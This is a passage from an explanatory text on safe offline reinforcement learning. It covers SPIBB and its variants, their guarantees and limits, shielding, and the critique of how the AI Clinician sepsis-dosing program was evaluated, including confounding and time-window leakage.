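### Changing only what the log supports

Safe policy improvement has a formal criterion:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge\rho(\pi_{\text{log}})-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here ρ is a policy's expected return in the real world, ζ is the loss the analyst is willing to accept, and δ is the accepted probability of losing more than ζ. Finding the best policy that meets this criterion exactly is computationally intractable, so SPIBB uses a simpler rule.

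The program first builds a model of the environment from the log. For each state and action, the model's reward is the average recorded reward, and its probability of moving to another state is the recorded frequency. Simply looking for the best policy in this model would be ordinary offline learning, with all the trouble that rare actions cause. SPIBB adds one constraint:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever } N(s,a)<N_\wedge$$

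N(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and N∧ is a threshold the analyst sets. The program calculates Q-values in the model, gives the remaining probability in each state to the common action with the highest Q-value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

In the earlier dosing example, the log had only two mornings on the triple dose. That is below the threshold of N∧ = 10, so SPIBB has the program give that dose at the doctors' rate of about one morning in 200, however high its estimated value. SPIBB keeps the program from acting on that estimate, whereas conservative Q-learning lowers the estimate itself.

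Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a small grid that a simulated agent has to cross, where the logging policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs of each size. Ordinary offline learning improved on the logging policy on average, but it produced catastrophic policies fairly often, even from large logs, because the logging policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. A method that maximises the worst-case return did even worse, because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and never headed for the goal. SPIBB avoided both failures, apart from slight losses with a low threshold and only ten recorded trajectories (complete sequences of decisions, such as a hospital stay, a conversation or a growing season).

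SPIBB's advantage depends on a good logging policy. When Laroche and colleagues used a poor, highly random one, ordinary learning beat SPIBB on small logs, both on average and in safety, because SPIBB stayed too close to the logging policy.

### A budget instead of a threshold

With N∧ = 10, an action with nine records is untouchable, while one with ten is open to any change. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, can change the probability of any action, but changes to rare actions cost more:

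$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon$$

In each state, the changes to the policy, each weighted by e(s, a), can total at most ε. The weight e(s, a) is a bound on the model's error for that action and is proportional to 1/√N(s, a), so four times as many records halve the weight of a change.

The table shows one update for a state with four possible actions. The values, the logging policy and the results for the two forms of SPIBB come from an example by Laroche and colleagues. The relaxed form can make rare actions less likely but never more likely. The Soft-SPIBB result assumes an error of 1 for each rare action, 0.2 for each common one and a budget of 0.4.

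| Action | Estimated value | Records | Logging policy | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | many | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | many | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| D | 4 | few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

SPIBB cannot change the probabilities of A or D, so it moves B's 40 per cent to C. The relaxed form also drops A, because A's estimated value is low. Soft-SPIBB uses part of its budget to raise D from 20 to 35 per cent, because D has the highest estimated value even though few records support it.

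In tests by Nadjahi and colleagues, Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. However, its mathematical guarantee turned out to be wrong. The proof assumed that the model's error does not grow much from one step to the next. On average, the error for the next state and action had to be less than 1/γ times the current error, or about 1.05 times when the discount factor γ is 0.95.

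Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, gave a simple counterexample to the assumption. In its smallest version, 100 patients receive the same treatment, then half move to one state and half to another. Each new state has 50 records, so the error is √2 (about 1.41) times as large as with 100. Patients on a ward often diverge like this. On randomly generated test problems with a discount factor above 0.6, they found no case in which the assumption held everywhere.

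Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by also requiring the new policy to appear at least as good as the logging policy in every state, judged by the average recorded returns. The repaired version has a valid guarantee, but they found that it needs huge amounts of data to be meaningful. When they tuned the algorithms for performance instead, they set δ to 1, which makes the guarantee empty because it holds only with probability at least 1 − δ.

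### When nobody knows the logging policy

Without the logging policy, SPIBB has nothing to copy. Simão and colleagues replace it with the frequencies in the log:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}$$

N(s) is the number of times state s appears. This estimate is the simplest form of behavioural cloning. If a state appears only once, the estimate gives the recorded action a probability of 1. If the state never appears, it gives every action the same probability. SPIBB would then fall back on choosing actions at random in situations that the doctors never faced or always avoided.

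Simão and colleagues' main theorem states how much of the guarantee survives. If an algorithm meets the safety criterion with a loss ζ and a failure probability δ when it knows the logging policy, then with the estimated policy it meets the criterion with

$$\hat\delta=\delta+2\delta',\qquad \hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of trajectories, and δ′ is the accepted probability of error in each of two estimates. The guarantee still compares the new policy with the real logging policy, which the program never sees.

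Scholl and colleagues later showed that Soft-SPIBB had no valid guarantee to carry over, so the theorem is useful only for plain SPIBB and the repaired algorithm.

### The proof and its weak steps

The proof splits the comparison into two parts:

$$\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})-\rho(\pi_{\text{log}})=\big[\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})-\rho(\hat\pi_{\text{log}})\big]+\big[\rho(\hat\pi_{\text{log}})-\rho(\pi_{\text{log}})\big]$$

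The first bracket is the new policy's gain over the estimated policy, which Simão and colleagues bound with SPIBB's original guarantee. But the proof of that guarantee requires SPIBB to fall back on the policy that generated the log, as Laroche and colleagues mention in a footnote. Simão and colleagues argue that the estimated policy can be treated as that policy because it could have generated the log and makes the recorded actions more likely than the true policy does.

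That argument is not enough, because the original guarantee concerns a policy that is fixed in advance. If that policy generated many logs, SPIBB would fail on at most a share δ of them. The estimated policy depends on the log, so it would be different for every new log. Similarly, someone who sees seven heads in ten tosses can't treat those tosses as a fresh sample from a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads, even though such a coin fits the tosses better than a fair coin does.

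The gap may matter little in practice. Laroche and colleagues also ran SPIBB on logs from a completely random policy while it fell back on a different policy, which breaks the same requirement. SPIBB still clearly beat the other algorithms, although it was not completely safe with thresholds of ten or less and logs of 20 trajectories or fewer.

The second bracket is the difference between the estimated policy and the real one. A policy's expected return depends only on how often it leads to each state and action, so two policies with similar visits have similar returns. Simão and colleagues compare both policies' expected visits with the visits in the log:

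$$\|\hat d-d\|_1\le\|d-d_{\mathcal D}\|_1+\|\hat d-d_{\mathcal D}\|_1$$

Here d stands for the discounted visits under the real logging policy, d̂ for those under the estimated one, and d_𝒟 for those in the log. The first distance on the right is sampling error. A standard inequality shows that it shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, which explains the square root in the theorem.

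The same inequality does not apply directly to the second distance, because it requires the policy to be independent of the log, and the estimated policy was fitted to the log. Simão and colleagues argue that the dependence helps, since a policy fitted to a log should match that log better than an unrelated one. They therefore use the same bound again, which gives the factor of 2 in the theorem. The claim is plausible, but they do not prove it.

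### How much data the guarantee needs

Take a problem with 50 states, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. With 1,000 trajectories and δ′ = 0.05, the loss that the theorem adds is

$$\frac{2}{0.05}\sqrt{\frac{600+12}{2{,}000}}\approx 22$$

No policy could lose that much, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing the added loss to 1, which is 5 per cent of the largest possible return, takes about 490,000 trajectories. Longer trajectories don't help, because the later decisions in a hospital stay depend on the earlier ones. A company with a popular chatbot might quickly record that many conversations. But Rhee's national stroke registry has only 129,033 patients, and a farm with one harvest a year would need far more fields than it has.

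The analyst can't reduce this loss by choosing a more cautious N∧. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise someone could take an empty log, pretend that an excellent policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of doing as well as that policy.

SPIBB's guarantee was already very loose before anyone had to estimate the logging policy. The original loss is

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat\rho(\pi_{\text{log}})\big)$$

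where V_max is the largest possible return and the part in brackets is the improvement that the model predicts. For the same problem with δ = 0.05 and N∧ = 7, a threshold that Simão and colleagues used in their tests, the first term is about 5,650. To bring it down to 1, the analyst would have to set N∧ to about 220 million. Estimating the logging policy adds little to a bound this loose. The formulas show which quantities matter, but at realistic sizes the evidence that SPIBB is safe has to come from experiments.

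### Tests in simulation

Simão and colleagues first generated random problems with 50 states and four actions. The logging policy in each was close to the best possible, so a new policy could easily do worse and had little room to improve on it. They repeated the test 250,000 times for each setting, with logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

With about 100 trajectories or more, SPIBB's worst 1 per cent of runs performed about as well with the estimated logging policy as with the true one. With fewer trajectories, they performed about as badly as the estimated policy itself, because SPIBB mostly copied that policy, which was a poor estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning and RaMDP, which penalises rewards for rare actions, had fairly high averages, but their worst runs were often much worse than plain imitation.

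On average, the algorithms did slightly better with the estimated policy than with the true one, which surprised Simão and colleagues. They attribute this to random errors in the estimate. In some states the estimated policy happens to favour good actions, and the program steers towards those states and away from those where the errors do harm.

The second test used a simulated helicopter. The state is the helicopter's position and velocity, and nine actions control the thrust. A run ends with a score of −1 if the helicopter goes too fast. Otherwise it ends when the helicopter leaves the permitted area, and the score ranges from −1 to 10, increasing the closer the helicopter is to one corner.

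The helicopter is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so the program cannot simply count records. Simão and colleagues used *pseudo-counts*, in which a recorded action counts for more the closer its state is to the current one. They estimated the logging policy either from these pseudo-counts or with a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions. For 1,000 logs of each size, the table shows how often the learned policy beat the logging policy's average score of 2.27, and the learned policy's mean score.

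| Algorithm | Logging policy | Better, 3,000 decisions | Mean score | Better, 10,000 decisions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | known | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB | neural estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| SPIBB | pseudo-counts | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | known | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB | neural estimate | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
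| Soft-SPIBB | pseudo-counts | 78.5% | 2.66 | 98.0% | 3.45 |
| RaMDP | not used | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Double-DQN | not used | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

Double-DQN is a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks and has no special protection against rare actions. With 3,000 decisions, it was nearly always worse than the logging policy, and its mean score was close to the lowest possible. Falling back on even a rough copy of the logging policy prevented most of this damage.

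On the smaller logs, though, not knowing the logging policy hurts performance a lot. SPIBB's success rate was 58.2 per cent, so it made things worse in about two runs out of five. Even the logging policy scored above its own average in 49.9 per cent of evaluations, because measured scores vary by chance. These results show both parts of the proof. The neural copy scored 1.47, which was 0.80 less than the real logging policy, and SPIBB then improved on the copy by 0.82, so almost all of the improvement went into making up for the copy's lower score. With 10,000 decisions, the copy was only 0.39 worse than the logging policy, and SPIBB improved on it by 1.09.

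Soft-SPIBB performed better when the copy was bad. With 3,000 decisions, the pseudo-count copy scored only 1.22, but Soft-SPIBB scored 2.66 using it. Soft-SPIBB was therefore the safer of the two algorithms on these tests, even though it lacks a valid guarantee. In its worst 1 per cent of runs, however, it scored 1.51 or less, well below the logging policy.

These results may not carry over to hospitals or conversations. Computer programs produced all the logs, and although the learning algorithm had to estimate the logging policy, the logs contained every input that policy used. Simão and colleagues also chose the settings by trying several values in the simulated task, which a hospital can't do. They report, however, that the results were not very sensitive to these settings. Pseudo-counts also need a sensible measure of distance between states. For a helicopter, this can be based on position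 and velocity, but it is much harder to measure how far apart two patients or two conversations are. Simão and colleagues name the lack of good uncertainty estimates for large problems as the main limitation of SPIBB.

An analyst can also test a policy on held-out records before adopting it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies this to single yes-or-no decisions. The method uses one part of the log to train a new policy, which may abstain in uncertain cases and leave the decision to the existing policy. The analyst then uses the other part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement, and adopts the new policy only if this bound is above zero. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the existing one at most 5 per cent of the time.

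### SPIBB on the ward

SPIBB's threshold and Soft-SPIBB's budget don't help on the invented ward, where the doctors treated mainly the severely ill and the log omits severity. The log contains a single state and two actions with 500 records each. With any N∧ up to 500, neither action counts as rare, so SPIBB can choose the one with the better recorded outcome, and it stops treatment. Soft-SPIBB also shifts toward stopping treatment, as far as its budget allows.

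Setting N∧ above 500 makes SPIBB copy the estimated logging policy. On this ward, that policy is the same as the behavioural clone described earlier, and patients die at a higher rate under it than under the doctors.

With enough data, the theorem even appears to guarantee that the harmful policy is an improvement. Suppose the ward had a million patients in the same proportions, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. With δ and δ′ both at 0.05, the two error terms add up to about 2 percentage points, while stopping treatment appears from the log to raise survival by almost 11 points. The formula then gives a guaranteed improvement of at least 8 points with a probability of at least 85 per cent, but survival actually falls by 9 points.

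The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Its error terms cover only sampling error. A guarantee that allows for hidden confounding needs a limit on how strong that confounding can be, such as the Γ that Kallus and Zhou use when they compare a policy with a baseline. Hess and colleagues extend their sharper bounds to the same comparison. SPIBB has no such limit, and raising N∧ does not make up for the lack of one.

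### Getting more out of a small log

SPIBB needs many records of each action, so researchers have looked for ways to use each record more than once. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses knowledge of which situations follow the same probabilities. For example, if a robot's motor fails equally often in many positions, the program can pool the records from all of them, so more actions pass the threshold.

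They also remove some actions without using any data. No optimal policy will choose an action whose best possible result is worse than a result the program could guarantee.

Engelen and colleagues tested both techniques on five simulated tasks, with 1,024 repetitions each. Pooling and removal each reduced the data SPIBB needed by a factor of about 100 on some of the tasks, and had no effect on others. A third technique, which uses a logic solver to find more actions to remove, was too slow to be practical. One solver took six hours to show that it could not remove a single action in a single state, and another had not produced an answer after twelve.

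Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate affects every situation that shares it. On three of the five tasks, the worst runs did worse than the logging policy, and these losses were larger with pooling than without. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem on a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is not very reassuring, because even the tightest known formula permitted a loss of about 2,895 on a simulated taxi task.

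The method also requires someone to know which probabilities are the same. An engineer may know this about a motor, but a doctor who pools two groups of patients is assuming that they respond alike. The invented ward shows how bad the results can be when they don't.

### Limiting danger as well as loss

A policy that is no worse than the logging policy can still be dangerous if the logging policy was dangerous too. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline and sets no lower limit on the safety of the policy it learns. They add a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions before the program chooses among the rest.

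The analyst specifies which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which moves between states are possible. The program estimates the probability of each move from the log and puts a margin around it, which is wider when there are fewer records. For each action, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal, assuming the worst values within the margins and the safest possible choices afterwards. If this probability is above a limit θ, the shield removes the action. It also removes the action from the logging policy and divides the probability that policy gave it equally among the remaining actions, so SPIBB never falls back on an action the shield has ruled out.

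Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four simulated tasks, estimating the logging policy from the data, as Simão and colleagues did. Shielded algorithms generally did better on small logs, and the gains were largest in the worst runs. On a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs with a shield was higher than the average of all runs without one, at every log size. On a task set on a frozen lake with holes, the shielded algorithms learned from small logs to avoid the holes but not yet to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones learned to do neither.

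The shield limits the risk of each action separately and does not count the risks already taken. Suppose one dose causes a serious bleed 10 per cent of the time and another never does. With a limit of 15 per cent, the shield allows the risky dose every morning, because the patient could always receive the safe one from the next day on. A patient who gets the risky dose on ten mornings has a 65 per cent chance of a bleed. Galesloot and colleagues accept this simplification to keep the calculation manageable.

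As the log grows, the margins also shrink and more actions pass a fixed limit. In some of the tests, the shielded logging policy got worse with more data. If the limit is too strict, some states may have no permitted action, and the program then allows the actions that come closest to meeting the limit.

The shield relies on the same log, so any hidden confounding affects it too. In the ward example, with death as the unsafe state and the test settings of Galesloot and colleagues, the margin for 500 records is about 7 percentage points. The worst-case death rate is then about 43 per cent with treatment and 22 per cent without. A shield with a limit of 25 per cent would forbid the treatment, even though it keeps more patients alive. The shield also changes the policy that SPIBB falls back on, so no choice of N∧ would restore the treatment.

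## Sepsis in intensive care: the AI Clinician and its critics

SPIBB's developers could test each learned policy in a simulator. Sepsis researchers have no simulator good enough for that, so they judge new policies mostly from the records of past patients. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis. The argument over it shows the problems of the invented ward in real data.

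In sepsis, blood pressure can fall so far that organs fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid, which refills the circulation, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave organs short of blood, but too much fluid can damage organs and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. Nobody knows the best balance, and practice varies widely.

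### Building the AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used two American databases. The first, MIMIC-III, provided 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one teaching hospital. They trained the program on 80 per cent of these and used the rest to choose between candidate models. They ran the final test on the second database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals.

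They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses. The k-means clustering algorithm then grouped blocks with similar values into 750 states. Each action combined one fluid level and one vasopressor level from this table, giving 25 possible actions.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
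|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The reward came only at the end, and was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. Returns ranged from −100 to 100.

Nobody had recorded the doctors' policy, so the researchers estimated it from the log as the share of patients in each state who received each action. They used similar counts to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. The AI Clinician then used the same repeated steps as SPIBB to look for the best policy in this model. It could choose only actions that doctors had taken fairly often, whereas SPIBB would have kept the doctors' own rate for the rare actions.

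Even so, the data was sparse. The 13,666 training patients had about 14 blocks each, or roughly 197,000 decisions across 18,750 combinations of state and action. That averages about ten decisions per combination, and rarely used doses had far fewer.

Gottesman and colleagues found with their own sepsis data that a different random start for the clustering can change most of the recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the clustering 500 times, trained a model on each version, and kept the model whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

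### The estimated benefit

To estimate these values, they used *weighted importance sampling*, a version of importance weighting that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but can bias it, especially when few patients have any weight. On the eRI records, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's.

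Without discounting, the average return is 100 × (1 − 2m) if a fraction m of the patients die. A return of 56.9 then means that about 22 per cent die, and 84.5 means that about 8 per cent die. The conversion is rough, since the actual hospital mortality in eRI was 16.4 per cent, but it implies that better doses of two familiar treatments would prevent more than half of all deaths. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed over the previous 10 to 15 years.

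They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference grew. Other figures in the paper suggest that the patients whose doses matched were less ill to begin with. The eRI patients were on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the program would have raised this to 30 per cent. So doctors gave no vasopressor 83 per cent of the time and the program recommended none 70 per cent of the time, which means the two must have agreed on giving none at least 53 per cent of the time. Vasopressor doses matched 58 per cent of the time in total, so in at least nine-tenths of the matches the patient received no vasopressor and the program recommended none. Patients who don't need a vasopressor are usually less ill, and fewer of them die whether or not the program's advice is good.

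The same problem affects the finding that mortality rose as the dose given differed more from the dose recommended. A dose can be far above the recommended one only if it is high, and doctors rarely give high doses unless the patient is very ill.

### The critics and the reply

In 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a detailed critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?* Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered it point by point the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

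The most serious objection concerned the evaluation. In most of Jeter and colleagues' runs, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors' policy. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same ranking. If an estimator ranks withholding both treatments above the doctors' actual care, outscoring the doctors on it is weak evidence that a policy is better.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that when weighted importance sampling evaluates a no-treatment policy, it discards every patient who received any treatment, leaving only the healthiest. They denied that this bias helped the AI Clinician, which recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They argued that if the bias were strong, the program would mostly have recommended no treatment.

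The first part of the reply is a concession that the estimator can rate a dangerous policy above the doctors. The second part rests on a confusion between learning a policy and evaluating it. The AI Clinician learned its doses from the model of how patients move between states. The researchers used importance weights only afterwards, to choose one of the 500 models and estimate its value. A bias at that stage would not push the recommended doses towards zero, but it could inflate the score, because any policy is scored only on patients whose doctors happened to follow it.

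In Gottesman and colleagues' own sepsis study, fewer than one in a hundred patients had any weight in the evaluation. Three of these critics, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were also members of the AI Clinician team.

The reply does not give an effective sample size for the AI Clinician, but it reports how often doctors took the recommended action. In 513 of the 750 states, they took it more than 5 per cent of the time. Komorowski and colleagues present this as a safety feature, because the program does not recommend treatments that doctors almost never use. But 5 per cent is very low for evaluation, and in the other 237 states the doctors took the recommended action no more often than that. Even if they had taken it half the time in every block, only one patient in 16,384 would match the recommendations in all 14 blocks, and the MIMIC-III test group had 3,417 patients.

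In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also offer evidence that their model of state changes was accurate. They used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. In the simulation, 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42. This very close match shows only that the model reproduces the results of the doctors' decisions. In the earlier example of two wards with identical logs, one model would reproduce both logs perfectly but be wrong about the effect of treatment in one of the wards.

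*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test in which Oberst and Sontag used a sepsis simulator, so they could see how a policy really performed. They learned a model and a policy from simulated records, then evaluated the policy using weighted importance sampling and the learned model. The estimates were too optimistic, and the policy performed poorly in the simulator. The simulator was much simpler than a patient, but the test shows that two evaluation methods can support the same bad policy.

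### Were the recommendations plausible?

Jeter and colleagues also worried that the AI Clinician would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. About two-thirds of the patients had received no vasopressor, and they took this as a sign that those patients didn't need the program. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this reasoning treats the doctors' decisions as the gold standard. In support of the program's strategy of giving more patients a low dose of vasopressor and less fluid, they cited a randomised trial in which early vasopressor treatment improved the control of shock. That trial makes the general strategy more believable, but it did not test the program's choice of patients or doses.

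Jeter and colleagues also argued that the reward should take account of short-term blood pressure, for which the usual target is at least 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues defended using 90-day survival, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can reduce long-term survival. This is a good reason not to reward blood pressure by itself. But a single reward at the end makes learning harder, since the program must learn which of the 14 or so decisions contributed to a death weeks later.

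The critique included a chart of one patient's blood pressure, with the doses the doctors gave and the doses Jeter and colleagues' own program suggested. Komorowski and colleagues objected that one patient proves nothing about a different model. They also found the case odd, because the doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, and they thought outside circumstances probably explained this. That is likely, but unrecorded circumstances can also affect thousands of less striking cases in the training data.

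Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues trained their own model and used 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors, so their work was not a failed replication of the original. Their data also left out the decision whether to start a vasopressor, which is one of the hardest. They calculated that 83.5 per cent of the eRI patients had sepsis and questioned the quality of the database. According to Komorowski and colleagues, that calculation left out more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection, and the true figure was about 10.4 per cent.

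The two sides agreed more about actual use than the tone of their debate suggests. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and that it might have learned to make some wrong decisions.

### Checking for dangerous doses

Researchers can find some mistakes without predicting whether a patient would survive. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clearly dangerous decisions and counted how often the doctors and the AI Clinician made them. Three of the AI Clinician's original developers were on the team. The table shows how often the doctors made each decision when the relevant situation arose.

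| Situation | Dangerous decision | Cases | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | The highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

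Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 dangerous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. The program did significantly better in three of the situations, but the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, which reduced its total to 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors made.

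This kind of check compares a recommendation with a medical rule instead of estimating an outcome, so it does not need logging probabilities. But it depends on whether the rule is right for the particular patient. When doctors left very low blood pressure untreated, the patients tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate (a sign of how well blood reaches the tissues) and no sedation. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. In that case, some of the decisions counted as dangerous were reasonable.

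The retrained program still recommended thousands of dangerous decisions, even though the researchers had penalised those decisions in training. The clustering may be one reason, because the program has to recommend the same dose for every patient in a state, even if some have a blood pressure of 50 and others 70. A shield like the one described in the previous section could use each patient's actual blood pressure to block a dangerous dose.

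The retrained policy's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original program and 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. But if returns still ranged from −100 to 100, as in the 2018 paper, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die, and the doctors' value of 0 would mean that about half of theirs do. In the MIMIC-III data used in 2018, 18.9 per cent of patients had died within 90 days. The counts of dangerous decisions are therefore much better evidence than the estimated values.

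Imperial College London's 2018 article *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced plans to test the AI Clinician in British hospitals. Researchers have since studied how doctors respond to its advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an interactive tool that shows a patient's history and the program's recommendations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, and the program agreed with the original doctors in only some of them. Experiments with scenarios can show whether advice changes a prescription, but not whether the new prescription is better, because no patient receives it.

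### Four-hour blocks that leak the future

Intensive care records are irregular. A monitor may store blood pressure every few minutes, a laboratory may report lactate twice a day, and a nurse may change an infusion at any time. Researchers divide the record into fixed time windows to get the regular steps that a Markov decision process needs. They average the measurements in each window, fill gaps with earlier values, and either add up the doses or take the highest one.

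Komorowski and colleagues called their four-hour windows a compromise between having enough data and following sudden changes. A doctor may change the vasopressor dose for a patient in shock several times in four hours, but the program represents the whole period as one state and one action.

The order of events within a window can cause a worse problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 from eight o'clock until nine, when the doctor starts a vasopressor, and 75 from then until noon. The average for the window is about 69. If the program uses this average as the state and the vasopressor as the action, the log appears to show a doctor giving the drug at a pressure of 69. The state includes the drug's effect, which nobody could have known at the time of the decision.

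*Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines this misalignment and its effect on recommendations. The misalignment can turn good advice into bad. In an invented example, 200 patients have a blood pressure of 50 and doctors give half of them a vasopressor. The drug works for 50 of the treated patients, of whom 5 die, and fails for the other 50, of whom 30 die. Of the 100 untreated patients, 50 die, so the drug reduces mortality from 50 to 35 per cent.

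In the misaligned log, the patients who responded to the drug have an average pressure of about 69, so they fall in a different state. The state with a pressure of 50 contains only treated patients who didn't respond, 60 per cent of whom died, and untreated patients, 50 per cent of whom died. A program that learns from this log would recommend no vasopressor at a pressure of 50. At the bedside, it would receive the pressure measured before the treatment decision, so it would withhold the drug from the patients who could benefit from it.

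Held-out records don't reveal the mistake if researchers prepare them the same way. The test patients who responded also end up in the other state, so the test data again shows 60 per cent mortality with treatment and 50 per cent without. A second hospital's records would give the same result. Researchers using weighted importance sampling or fitted Q-evaluation would still approve the bad policy, because both methods use the same states. This differs from hidden confounding because the hospital recorded the blood pressure from before the decision, but the averaging removed it.

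The remedy is to build each state only from information available before the action, for example by pairing the doses in one window with the measurements from the window before. A realistic test would also give the program its data in the order a doctor would receive it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* examines the effects of time windows in a simulated trial of insulin dosing. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged a related problem in 2018, which was that the AI Clinician had some laboratory results before the doctors would have.

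### One, two, four or eight hours

If states come from the previous window, long windows make them out of date. With four-hour windows, the program might choose a dose at noon using an average that includes measurements from eight o'clock. Shorter windows reduce this delay but require more decisions. Over 72 hours, eight-hour windows require 9 decisions, four-hour windows 18 and one-hour windows 72.

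Importance weighting gets harder as the number of decisions grows. Suppose doctors take the recommended action 90 per cent of the time, independently at each step. With eight-hour steps, they follow the policy for the full 72 hours in 39 per cent of patients. The figure falls to 15 per cent with four-hour steps and about one patient in 2,000 with one-hour steps. The real drop would be smaller, because doctors often leave an infusion unchanged for hours, so consecutive decisions tend to be the same.

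In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They examined how step size affected the states, behavioural cloning, the learned policies and off-policy evaluation under two learning setups, and found that the effect depended on the setup. Policies with one- or two-hour steps performed best overall and were the most stable, provided that the researchers used a static estimate of the doctors' policy.

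The four-hour window became a convention in this field, and these results are a good reason to test alternatives. They don't establish that hourly advice would save more patients, because the comparison relies on old records and has the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. Sun and Tang treat step size as a central design choice, and researchers who try only one size can't tell how much their conclusions depend on it.

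### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

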